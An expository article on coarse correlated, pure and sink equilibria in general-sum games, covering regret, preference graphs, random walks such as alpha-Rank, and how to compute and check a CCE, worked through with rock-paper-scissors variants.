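# Coarse correlated equilibria, pure equilibria and sink equilibria in general-sum games

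## The equilibrium concepts and the idea of regret

An equilibrium is a way of playing a game that no player has reason to abandon alone. The best-known kind is the Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently of one another. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise, but many games have none otherwise. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in the worst case, even with two players, so simple learning rules cannot be expected to reach one quickly in general.

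Coarse correlated equilibria and sink equilibria relax Nash equilibrium in different ways. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a probability distribution over joint choices from which no player would gain, on average, by switching to one fixed action picked in advance. A sink equilibrium is a set of joint choices, with no probabilities attached, that players can enter but not leave when they change actions one at a time to improve their own payoffs.

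### Games and Nash equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, a finite set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$, and a payoff $u_i$ for each player that depends on everyone's actions. A profile $a = (a_i, a_{-i})$ is one action for each player, where $a_{-i}$ is the actions of everyone except $i$. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not add up to zero, so players can have common as well as conflicting interests.

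Rock-paper-scissors with punished ties is a small example. A win pays 1, a loss pays 0, and a tie costs each player 1. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1, −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Paper | 1, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Scissors | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Both players want to avoid ties, and they disagree about who should win.

A pure equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by changing only their own action:

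$$u_i(a) \ge u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } b_i.$$

A pure equilibrium is strict if any player who changes action alone becomes worse off. A player considering such a change knows exactly what the others are doing. Rock-paper-scissors with punished ties has no pure equilibrium, because after a tie either player could have won by choosing differently, and after a decided round the loser could have.

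A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over player $i$'s own actions. The players draw independently, so the probability of a profile is the product of the probabilities of its parts. In a mixed Nash equilibrium no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone:

$$u_i(x) \ge u_i(b_i, x_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } b_i.$$

Checking single actions $b_i$ is enough, because the payoff of a mixed deviation is an average of their payoffs. The player now knows the probabilities with which the others choose their actions, but not which actions they drew.

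Against an opponent who mixes uniformly over Rock, Paper and Scissors, every action wins, loses and ties a third of the time and earns $(1 + 0 - 1)/3 = 0$. Uniform mixing by both players is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. Suppose the row player never used Scissors in an equilibrium. Rock would then always do worse for the column player than Paper, so the column player would never use Rock. Against only Paper and Scissors, the row player's Paper always does worse than Scissors, so the row player would drop Paper too and always play Rock. The column player would answer with Paper, and the row player would then do better by switching to Scissors, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The same argument works for any omitted action and for either player. Both must therefore use all three actions, which requires the three to be equally good, and they are equally good only when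 the opponent plays each with equal probability.

### Letting the choices depend on each other

Correlated equilibrium drops the independence. The usual story has a mediator who draws a profile from a distribution $p$ that everybody knows, then privately tells each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every drawn action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

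$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

A player deciding whether to disobey knows $p$ and their own drawn action, and can infer from these what the other players have probably been told.

A traffic light can coordinate two drivers' choices. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) uses a version in which a driver who stops gets 0, and a driver who goes gets 1 if the other stops and −5 if both go. The light picks (Stop, Go) or (Go, Stop) with equal chance. On green, a driver can infer that the other has red, so going earns 1 instead of 0. On red, the other driver is going, so stopping earns 0 instead of −5. Drivers who randomise independently cannot reproduce this, because if each goes some of the time, they will sometimes both go.

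A similar arrangement works in rock-paper-scissors with punished ties. The mediator draws one of the six untied profiles with equal probability. A player told Rock knows that the opponent has Paper or Scissors, each with probability 1/2. Rock then earns 1/2 on average, Scissors 0 and Paper −1/2, so the player obeys. The same reasoning applies to the other two messages. Each player earns 1/2 on average, compared with 0 in the Nash equilibrium.

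### Deciding before the message arrives

For a CCE the mediator draws from $p$ as before, but each player must choose between following the mediator and playing a fixed action before hearing anything. The condition is that for every player $i$ and every action $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(a) \ge \sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

When deciding whether to deviate from a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a player knows the distribution but nothing about the draw. *Correlated optimin* (2026) distinguishes the two concepts by when the player deviates, which is before the recommendation in a CCE and after it in a correlated equilibrium.

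Take the distribution that puts probability 1/2 on (Scissors, Paper) and 1/2 on (Paper, Scissors). These two profiles are its support, meaning the profiles to which it gives positive probability. Each player wins half the time and loses half the time, for an average of 1/2. A player who opts out faces an opponent who plays Paper half the time and Scissors half the time:

| Fixed action | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Average |
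|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 |

No fixed action earns more than 1/2, so the distribution is a CCE, though only just, since Rock earns exactly 1/2. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play Paper knows that the opponent will play Scissors, and switching to Rock would turn a certain loss into a certain win. Hartline uses the same two profiles to separate the concepts in a version of the game with different payoffs.

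The coarse condition misses this deviation because a player who commits to Rock must play it after the Scissors message as well as after the Paper message. Replacing Paper with Rock gains 1 and replacing Scissors with Rock loses 1. Each happens half the time, so the average gain is zero.

*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) shows the value of the mediator's message by duplicating actions. A player gets two identical copies of one action, and the mediator's choice between them can reveal something about the other players' draws. A CCE survives any such split of the probability, because the player commits before seeing which copy comes up. A correlated equilibrium may not, because seeing one copy can tell the player enough to make a different action better. Brandl proves that CCE is the only concept that is unaffected by how the copies are used, meets some conditions of continuity,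 convexity and consistency across games, and recommends a dominant action (one better than all the player's others whatever anyone else does) whenever there is one. Correlated equilibrium is guaranteed to survive only splits that reveal nothing, but it never recommends a strictly dominated action, one that some other action beats against everything the opponents might do.

The coarse condition is enough only if players can be held to a decision made in advance. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, consider a device that plays on behalf of everyone who signs up. If the players instead receive advice and act for themselves, the player told to play Paper will ignore the advice.

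### How the concepts nest

Every pure equilibrium is a mixed Nash equilibrium in which the players put all their probability on one action. Every mixed Nash equilibrium gives a correlated equilibrium, because with independent draws a player's own message carries no news about the others, and obeying is optimal after the message if it was optimal before. And every correlated equilibrium is a CCE: fix an alternative $b_i$, add up the correlated inequalities over all the actions $a_i$ a player might be told, and the coarse inequality comes out. So

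$$\text{pure} \subseteq \text{mixed Nash} \subseteq \text{correlated} \subseteq \text{coarse correlated}.$$

A finite game may have no pure equilibrium, but Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed one, which is also a correlated equilibrium and a CCE. Barakat (2025) explains in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* that the set of correlated equilibria and the set of CCEs are each a convex polytope, a region cut out by finitely many linear inequalities, so any average of two CCEs is again a CCE. Nash equilibria lack this property. For example, the traffic light averages two pure equilibria but is not a Nash equilibrium.

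When every player has exactly two actions, the correlated and coarse sets coincide. Suppose a driver commits to Go. This changes the driver's action only on red, so it amounts to deciding to run red lights. Obeying the light earns 1/2 on average, while always going earns −2 because the other driver goes half the time. (Barakat's notes mistakenly give the payoff from always going as 1/2, but even then committing to Go would be no better than obeying.) The difference of 5/2 is the 5 points lost by running a red light times the one-half chance of meeting one.

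With a third action, a commitment overrides two messages, and a loss on one can offset a gain on the other, as happened with Rock. Correspondingly, with $n$ players and $m$ actions each, a correlated equilibrium has to satisfy $nm(m-1)$ inequalities and a CCE only $nm$. These counts are equal when there are two actions, but for rock-paper-scissors they are 12 and 6.

### Regret

The coarse inequality has a second reading, in which there is no mediator. Suppose the same players repeat a game for $T$ rounds and play profile $a^t$ in round $t$. Player $i$'s regret, averaged per round, is

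$$R_i^T = \max_{b \in A_i} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_i(b, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\big].$$

A player's external regret, or regret for short, is what the best fixed action would have earned over the past rounds minus what the player actually earned. The comparison keeps the other players' moves the same, although real opponents might have reacted to the change.

If two players alternate between (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors) for ten rounds, each earns 5. Playing Rock in every round would also have earned 5, Scissors 0 and Paper −5, so each player's regret is zero. If both instead play Rock for ten rounds, each earns −10. Playing Paper in every round would have earned 10, so each player's regret is 2 per round.

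The record of play can be treated as a distribution that gives each round weight $1/T$. The condition that player $i$'s regret is at most zero then matches the coarse inequality for player $i$ term by term. A record in which no player has positive regret is therefore a CCE, which is why CCEs appear in the study of learning. A no-regret learning rule is one whose average regret per round falls to zero or below, whatever the other players do.

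Correlated equilibrium corresponds to swap regret, which compares a player's average payoff with what they would have earned by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. In the alternating record, playing Rock in place of every Paper would have raised the average from 1/2 to 1, so the swap regret is 1/2 even though the external regret is zero.

### Where the ideas came from

The statistician James Hannan studied regret in 1957, before correlated and coarse correlated equilibria had been defined. His strategies respond at each stage to a smoothed version of the opponent's past frequencies of play, and he proved bounds on what he called modified regret. In *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) blame his cryptic style and notation for the long neglect of his paper. Computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered its significance in the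 1990s.

Aumann (1974) introduced correlated equilibrium in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. According to Forges and Ray's fifty-year review, it was a by-product of his main question, which was what happens when players base their choices on events whose odds they may disagree about, such as horse races. One of his examples has a correlated equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of 5, while no Nash equilibrium gives both more than 14/3.

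In some games no such improvement is possible, and Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial went further in 1978 with what they called a simple extension of Aumann's schemes. Their example, as Forges and Ray present it, is this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Removing strictly dominated actions one after another leaves only (Top, Left), which is the unique correlated equilibrium and gives each player a payoff of 3. But choosing each of the three diagonal profiles with probability 1/3 gives each player an expected payoff of 4, and a player who deviates to a fixed action gets at most 8/3. This distribution is therefore a CCE, with a margin of at least 4/3, even though the row player plays Bottom a third of the time and Top is better than Bottom against every column action.

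Later authors called these distributions "weak correlated equilibria". Researchers studying learning, who reached the same distributions through Hannan's work, called them the Hannan set. The name "coarse correlated equilibrium" appears in a 2004 book by Peyton Young.

### From a payoff table to a prediction

Someone who wants to predict play from a payoff table has to find any pure equilibria, the sink equilibria and the CCEs, and then see where they overlap. Rock-paper-scissors with punished ties has no pure equilibrium. Its only Nash equilibrium has a payoff of 0, while the two-profile CCE and the six-profile correlated equilibrium both have a payoff of 1/2. The no-regret condition alone allows all three as long-run averages, so predicting what two learners will do requires more information about the game and how they learn.

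## Finding pure and sink equilibria from the graph of profitable deviations

The preference graph of a game has a node for every profile. An arc runs from one profile to another if a single player could make the change and would earn at least as much after it. The graph is enough to find both the pure equilibria and the sink equilibria:

1. List the profiles.
2. Take each pair of profiles that differ in one player's action and compare that player's two payoffs. Draw an arc towards the higher payoff, or an arc in each direction if they are equal.
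3. Sort the profiles into strongly connected components. Two profiles belong to the same component if a path of arcs leads from each to the other.
4. Keep the components that no arc leaves. These are the sink equilibria.

Rock-paper-scissors with punished ties has nine profiles. Each player can change to two other actions, so every profile has four neighbours and there are 18 pairs to compare. After a decided round only the loser can gain, and only by switching to the action that beats the opponent's, since a tie pays less than a loss. Each decided profile therefore has exactly one arc out of it, and the arcs join up (R, P and S are the three actions, with the row player's first):

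$$(R,P)\to(S,P)\to(S,R)\to(P,R)\to(P,S)\to(R,S)\to(R,P).$$

At a tie, each player gains by switching to either of the other two actions, so each of the three ties has four outgoing arcs and no incoming ones. The six profiles with a winner form a strongly connected component with no outgoing arcs, and this component is the only sink equilibrium.

Apart from its labels, this is a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 to show that fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, can fail to converge. Biggar and Shames (2025) explain in *Preference graphs* that Shapley specified only how each player ranks the actions, so the failure occurs with any payoffs that fit those rankings. They also prove that the game's graph is the smallest two-player graph with neither a pure equilibrium nor a cycle of four profiles.

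### Why every game has a sink

Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) introduced sink equilibria in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* and gave a short argument that they always exist. Shrinking each strongly connected component to a single node gives a graph with no cycles, because components on a common cycle would be a single component. A path in this graph can't repeat a node, and there are finitely many nodes, so following arcs from any node eventually leads to a component that no arc leaves, which is a sink equilibrium.

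A sink is also a minimal set closed under better replies. A closed set contains every profile reachable from its members, and every profile in a sink can be reached from every other, so no proper nonempty subset of the sink is closed.

A game can have several sinks. In the traffic game from the previous section, arcs lead from (Stop, Stop) and (Go, Go) to the two profiles in which exactly one driver goes, and each of those two profiles is a sink. Biggar and Shames (2022) prove in *The graph structure of two-player games* that a two-player game with more than one sink must contain a pair of actions for each player whose four profiles form the same graph as the traffic game. Zero-sum games cannot contain this four-profile graph, so they always have exactly one sink.

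### What ties change

A strict pure equilibrium is always a one-profile sink, since every arc at it points inwards. Whether other pure equilibria are sinks depends on how ties count. In this game the row player earns 1 against Left with either action:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

(Top, Left) is a pure equilibrium and (Bottom, Right) is a strict one. If ties count as arcs, the row player can move from (Top, Left) to (Bottom, Left) without changing their payoff. The column player then gains 2 by switching to Right. Either player would lose by deviating from (Bottom, Right), so it is the only sink. If only strict improvements count as arcs, no arc leaves (Top, Left) and the game has two sinks.

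Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) state in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* that a single profile is closed under strict improvements exactly when it is a pure equilibrium. If ties, meaning deviations that leave the player's payoff unchanged, are also counted, it is closed exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Whether ties are counted rarely matters when payoffs are measured with noise, because an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can remove them all.

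In some games every sink is a pure equilibrium. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, calls a game acyclic if every sequence of strict improvements ends, and weakly acyclic if every profile has at least one such sequence leading to a pure equilibrium. When the graph includes only strict improvements, a game is weakly acyclic exactly when every sink contains a single profile.

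Finite games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves are always weakly acyclic, but profitable deviations can still form cycles. A player who deviates profitably may also change their plan for a position that play does not currently reach. This extra change does not lower the player's payoff when it happens, but it can give another player a reason to deviate. If players never make such extra changes, every sequence of profitable deviations ends.

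### How long the search takes

When the game is given as a payoff table, the search is fast and doesn't require every arc. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) fix the other players' actions, sort the remaining player's actions by payoff, and draw arcs only between neighbours in that order, plus an extra arc to close each group of ties into a cycle. A chain of these arcs replaces each omitted one, so the components stay the same.

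With three players and 100 actions each, there are a million profiles and about 150 million pairs. The sorted lists need only about 3 million arcs, roughly the number of payoffs in the table. The running time is proportional to the size of the table, apart from a logarithmic factor for sorting.

With many players, the payoff table is too big. A hundred players with two actions each have $2^{100}$ profiles, even though a short description, such as a road map with a formula for delays, may determine all the payoffs. For graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on the neighbours in a network, Hakim and colleagues note that finding the sinks is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time.

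*On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria* (Mirrokni and Skopalik, 2009) proves the same for deciding whether a given profile lies in a sink in several other classes of games. One is weighted congestion games, where players choose among shared resources and some players cause more congestion than others. In the proof, the players' actions encode the memory of a simple computer, and each round of improving moves carries out one step of its program. A certain profile lies in a sink if and only if the program runs forever.

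Even a walk that is sure to end in a sink may take too long to be useful. Goemans and colleagues show that some games have profiles from which every best-response path to a sink is exponentially long.

### Best responses or all improvements

Goemans and colleagues allowed the arcs to be any moves players make with positive probability, but worked out only the case in which players always move to a best response. The best-response graph keeps only arcs that strictly raise the mover's payoff and lead to one of the mover's best actions. It therefore has fewer arcs than the preference graph, so a set with an exit in the preference graph may have none in the best-response graph. Every preference-graph sink contains at least one best-response sink, but best-response sinks can also exist outside the preference-graph sinks.

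Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, is a mild example. A loser now gains by switching to a tie as well as to a win, so arcs lead back to the ties and all nine profiles form one sink. In the best-response graph, a loser always switches to the winning action, so the sink is the same six-profile cycle as in the version with punished ties.

The two graphs can also disagree about whether play ends at a pure equilibrium. Biggar and Shames use a graph called the Inner Diamond to show this. The following payoffs to the row player produce it, with the column player receiving the negative of each:

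| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| Centre | −4 | 4 | −3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 3 | 0 |

(Bottom, Right) is a strict pure equilibrium. Best responses starting from (Top, Left) never find it:

$$(\text{Top},\text{Left})\to(\text{Top},\text{Middle})\to(\text{Centre},\text{Middle})\to(\text{Centre},\text{Left})\to(\text{Top},\text{Left}).$$

No best response leaves these four profiles, so the best-response graph has a second sink. But at (Top, Left) the column player, who is losing 4, could also move to Right and win 2, a smaller improvement than moving to Middle and winning 4. The row player would then gain by moving to Bottom, which reaches the equilibrium. The preference graph includes this path, and (Bottom, Right) is its only sink.

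The four-profile cycle is a poor prediction for players who keep track of averages. A row player who spends equal time at each profile earns an average of 0 per round, but would have earned $(2+3)/2 = 2.5$ by always playing Bottom. Biggar and Shames point out that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every zero-sum game and so cannot stay on the cycle. In fictitious play, players best-respond to the whole record of the opponent's play instead of only the latest action.

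They also have a structural reason for preferring the preference graph. Removing an action from the game leaves the preference arcs among the remaining profiles unchanged, but it can change the best-response arcs, because another action becomes the best response if the removed one was the best. In favor of the best-response graph, they cite Pangallo and colleagues (2019), who found that best-response cycles in randomly generated games closely track how a broad range of learning rules behave.

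### Dominated actions and safe actions

The preference graph has a weakness of its own, which is that its sinks can include actions that nobody should play. Biggar and Shames give a graph with two actions for one player and three for the other in which this happens. These payoffs have the same property:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

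Right is strictly dominated because Middle always pays the column player 1 more. But at (Bottom, Left), the column player earns 0 and gains by moving to Right. The row player then gains by moving to Top, the column player gains by moving to Middle and then to Left, and the row player gains by moving back to Bottom. All six profiles form a single sink.

This cannot happen in a best-response sink. Suppose a player uses a strictly dominated action in some profile of the sink. That player can move to a best response, and the new profile must be in the sink because no arc leaves the sink. A path must lead from there back to the original profile, and along it the player has to switch back to the dominated action. A dominated action is never a best response, so the graph has no such arc. In the game above, the best-response sink is the cycle of four profiles that use only Left and Middle.

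The same argument rules out any action that is never a best response to a definite choice by the others, and some of those are perfectly sensible. Matching pennies with a safe option has one. Each player chooses H, T or S. If both choose H or T, the row player wins when they match and the column player wins when they differ, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The safe action S earns 0.8 against H or T:

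| | H | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.8 |
| T | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.8 |
| S | 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (Yan, Duan and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar game, with a third action that pays $1-\varepsilon$ against either of the other two.

A player who knows that the opponent is playing H can earn 1 with the right reply, which beats the 0.8 from S. The same is true against T, and against S both H and T earn 1. So S is never a best response to a known action. The best-response graph has a single sink, the cycle of the four profiles in which both players use H or T:

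$$(H,H)\to(H,T)\to(T,T)\to(T,H)\to(H,H).$$

The preference graph has a larger sink. At each of these four profiles, the loser can also improve from 0 to 0.8 by switching to S. This adds the four profiles with exactly one S, which are (H,S), (T,S), (S,H) and (S,T). From each of them, the player using S can improve from 0.8 to 1 and return to the cycle. No improvement leads to (S,S), because the second player to switch to S would fall from 1 to 0. The sink therefore has eight profiles when only strict improvements count. Counting ties adds arcs, such as the row player's switch between H and T against S, which leaves the row player's payoff unchanged, but it adds no profiles.

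S earns 0.8 against an opponent who plays H and T with equal probability, while H and T each earn 0.5. The game has a mixed Nash equilibrium in which each player uses S with probability 3/13. A prediction based on the best-response sink would leave out S, which is useful because the player does not know what the opponent will do.

A reasonable compromise is to delete strictly dominated actions first and then find the sinks of the preference graph. In the two-by-three game, this removes Right and leaves the four-profile cycle. In matching pennies with a safe option, it changes nothing, because no other action or mixture always does better than S. The compromise also fits Biggar and Shames's point that common learning rules abandon dominated actions in the long run, even when these actions belong to a sink.

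### Random walks and the ranking of trained agents

A sink shows which profiles may keep recurring but not how often. A random walk on the graph gives each profile a probability, although these probabilities need not form a CCE. In the version that Goemans and colleagues use, a randomly drawn player moves to a best response at each step. The walk enters a sink with probability 1, and the share of steps it spends at each profile there converges in the long run. On the six-profile cycle of rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, each profile's long-run share is 1/6.

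These shares depend on which arcs the walk uses and how likely each one is. For matching pennies with a safe option they are:

| Moves in the walk | Four profiles with only H and T | Four profiles with exactly one S |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses | 1 | 0 |
| Strict improvements, all equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Strict improvements, in proportion to the gain | 9/13 | 4/13 |

In the last row, the walk chooses each move with probability proportional to its gain, as Hakim and colleagues do. At (H,H), the column player can gain 1 by switching to T or 0.8 by switching to S, so the walk goes to (H,T) with probability 5/9 and to (H,S) with probability 4/9. From (H,S), the only strict improvement leads to (H,T). Each profile with one S therefore gets 4/9 as many visits as the profile that leads to it. Biggar and Shames regard this weighting as plausible but say that nobody has yet established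 a canonical choice. All walks that use every arc of the preference graph have the same sinks and differ only in their probabilities.

When a game has several sinks, the starting profile also affects which one a walk reaches. In the game that illustrated ties, the row player gains 2 by moving from (Top, Right) to (Bottom, Right), and the column player gains 1 by moving from (Top, Right) to (Top, Left). Both destinations are equilibria. If the walk excludes ties and chooses moves with probability proportional to their gains, a walk from (Top, Right) ends at (Bottom, Right) with probability 2/3 and at (Top, Left) with probability 1/3.

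Hakim and colleagues count ties, but give each a probability that shrinks towards zero, because they treat a tie as a slow drift between two equally good actions. The walk may then stay at (Top, Left) for a very long time, but it eventually drifts to Bottom, so it now reaches (Bottom, Right) with probability 1. Their algorithm finds such temporary traps, merges each into a single node, and replaces the slow exits with ordinary ones until no traps remain. It computes the probability of ending in each sink from every starting profile, in time of order $E^{4/3}$ for a graph with $E$ arcs.

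Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, used a walk of this kind to rank trained AI agents. Each action in the game is an agent, and the payoffs are the agents' results against one another. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes a version of the method in which a small perturbation on every arc keeps the walk from getting stuck in one sink. The walk then has a single long-run distribution, and the ranking follows the share of time it spends at each profile.

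*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, lists two advantages of α-Rank. It can handle agents that beat each other in a cycle, which the Elo ratings used in chess cannot, and it is feasible in general games where rankings based on Nash equilibria are not. α-Rank gave all three actions equal ranks in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. Equal ranks are sensible if the size of a win means little, but they discard information when some wins are worth more than others.

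Yan and colleagues preferred strict best responses for the same purpose. Training one agent while the others stay fixed is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and if the training succeeds, the result is a best response. One of their scores for a profile is the lowest average payoff on any cycle in its sink, or 0 if the profile is outside every sink. If both players are weighted equally, the four H and T profiles in matching pennies with a safe option score 1/2 and the other five score 0. One of those five, (H,S), gives the players an average payoff of 0.9, but it scores 0 because the column player would switch to T.

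### How often walks reach a pure equilibrium

Random games give some idea of how common pure equilibria are. Suppose that $n$ players have $k$ actions each and that all payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution. In a given profile, one player's action is a best response to the others with probability $1/k$, and every player's action is a best response with probability $1/k^n$. There are $k^n$ profiles, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average. In large games, the number of pure equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of games have none.

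In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) study games with at least one pure equilibrium. They call such a game connected if a path of best responses leads from every profile that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. As the number of actions grows, the share of these games that are not connected tends to about 1.3% with three players and 0.002% with four. The share tends to zero as the number of players grows, however many actions each player has. But with two players and many actions, almost none of these games are connected.

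Tracing paths backwards from an equilibrium shows why the number of players matters so much. For each player, $k-1$ profiles differ from the equilibrium only in that player's action, and that player's best response from any of them leads back to the equilibrium. A path can reach one of these profiles from further away only if some other player's action in it is a best response, which has a probability of about $1/k$ for each of the $n-1$ others. On average, then, about $n-1$ of these profiles extend the path backwards, and the same holds at each further step.

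With two players the average is one, and a family tree with an average of one child per parent eventually dies out. With three players the average is two, and the tree that starts from any one player's changes dies out with probability 0.2. All three trees die out with probability about $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Dividing this by the 63% of games that have a pure equilibrium gives the 1.3%.

These results are about typical games with independent payoffs, but games that people design or study often have more structure. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in the 2000s that no rule based only on a player's own preferences and the previous profile can lead to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Johnston and colleagues show that the exceptions are rare among random games with many players. The path to an equilibrium may also be long, so players who are likely to reach one eventually may not reach it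 soon.

The choice of graph matters a lot in two-player games. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza about random two-player games that have a pure equilibrium. As the number of actions grows, the share of these games in which every profile has a path of best responses to a pure equilibrium tends to zero, but the share tends to one if the path can use any improving move. A best-response walk in a large two-player game is therefore likely to get trapped in a cycle like the one in the Inner Diamond, while a walk on the preference graph is likely to leave it. In the 37% of games without a pure equilibrium, neither walk can stop, and every sink has at least four profiles.

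## Computing and checking a coarse correlated equilibrium

To find a CCE, treat the probability of each profile as an unknown. Write

$$g_{i,b}(a) = u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)$$

for what player $i$ gains at profile $a$ by playing $b$ instead. A CCE is any solution of

$$p(a) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \sum_a p(a) = 1, \qquad \sum_a p(a)\, g_{i,b}(a) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } b.$$

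The payoff table determines the gains, so every condition is linear in the unknowns. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which is a set of linear conditions, usually with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. Computers can solve linear programmes in time polynomial in their size. The conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium are not linear, because the players randomise independently and their probabilities multiply.

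With three players and 100 actions each, the linear programme has a million unknowns but only 300 inequalities on the gains from deviating, compared with 29,700 for correlated equilibrium.

### Checking a distribution

Checking a distribution that somebody proposes takes only arithmetic:

1. Compute each player's expected payoff under the distribution.
2. For each player, work out how often the others play each combination of their actions. These are the marginal probabilities.
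3. Compute what each fixed action would earn against those marginals.
4. Subtract the payoff in step 1 from each result in step 3, and take the largest gain over all players and actions.

The distribution is a CCE if the largest gain is at most zero. With two players, step 2 only needs the frequencies of the opponent's actions. With three or more, it needs the joint frequencies of the other players' actions, because those actions may depend on each other.

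In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, the uniform distribution on the six untied profiles gives each player a payoff of 1/2, as the first section showed. The opponent plays each action a third of the time, so every fixed action earns 0. The largest gain from switching to a fixed action is −1/2, which is below 0, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

An approximate CCE, or $\varepsilon$-CCE, is a distribution whose largest gain is at most $\varepsilon$. (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors) form a CCE at equal probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the column player earns 0.4 but would earn 0.6 by always playing Rock, because the row player plays Scissors 60% of the time. The largest gain is 0.2, so this is a 0.2-CCE. General results are usually stated for payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Payoffs in this game range from −1 to 1, so the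 gain becomes 0.1 on that scale.

Two definitions of approximate correlated equilibrium are in use. One limits a player's total gain from any rule for replacing recommended actions, and the other limits the gain from each single replacement. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, point out that the second is a weak requirement when players have many actions. For example, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a mediator who recommends each of 100 actions 1% of the time always satisfies the second definition at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, because a single replacement gains at most 1 and applies only 1% of the time.

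### How few profiles are enough

If a game has $N$ actions in total, summed over the players, then some CCE has a support of at most $N+1$ profiles. Suppose a CCE uses more than $N+1$ profiles. Some nonzero change in their probabilities preserves both their sum and the average gain from switching to each of the $N$ actions, because these conditions are $N+1$ linear equations in more than $N+1$ unknowns. Moving the probabilities in that direction until one reaches zero gives a CCE with fewer profiles. This step can be repeated until at most $N+1$ remain.

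The same argument works for a CCE that maximises a linear objective, such as the total payoff, because moving in at least one of the two opposite directions does not lower the objective.

For rock-paper-scissors the bound is seven profiles, although two are enough. Other games need a number closer to the bound. Suppose two players have $m$ actions each, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if their actions match. If a distribution uses fewer than $m$ profiles, the row player never plays some action, and the column player would lose nothing by always choosing it. In a CCE the row player would then earn 0. But the column player must play some action at least $1/m$ of the time, so the row player could earn at least $1/m$ by always playing that action. Every CCE therefore needs at least $m$ profiles.

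A correlated equilibrium can require positive probability on far more action profiles than a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) does. Babichenko and colleagues cite an $m$-action generalisation of rock-paper-scissors whose only correlated equilibrium is uniform over all $m^2$ profiles. With 100 actions per player, that equilibrium uses 10,000 profiles, while some CCE of the same game uses at most 201.

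A small error allows much smaller supports when the game is large. Draw $k$ profiles independently from any CCE and give each draw weight $1/k$. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that a particular fixed action gains $\varepsilon$ or more against this sample is at most $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, there are $nm$ fixed actions to worry about, so some sample avoids all of these gains once

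$$k > \frac{2(\ln m + \ln n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For two players with a million actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 2,900 draws are enough, compared with an exact bound of 2,000,001. For three players with 100 actions each, the formula gives 1,141 draws, which is worse than the exact bound of 301.

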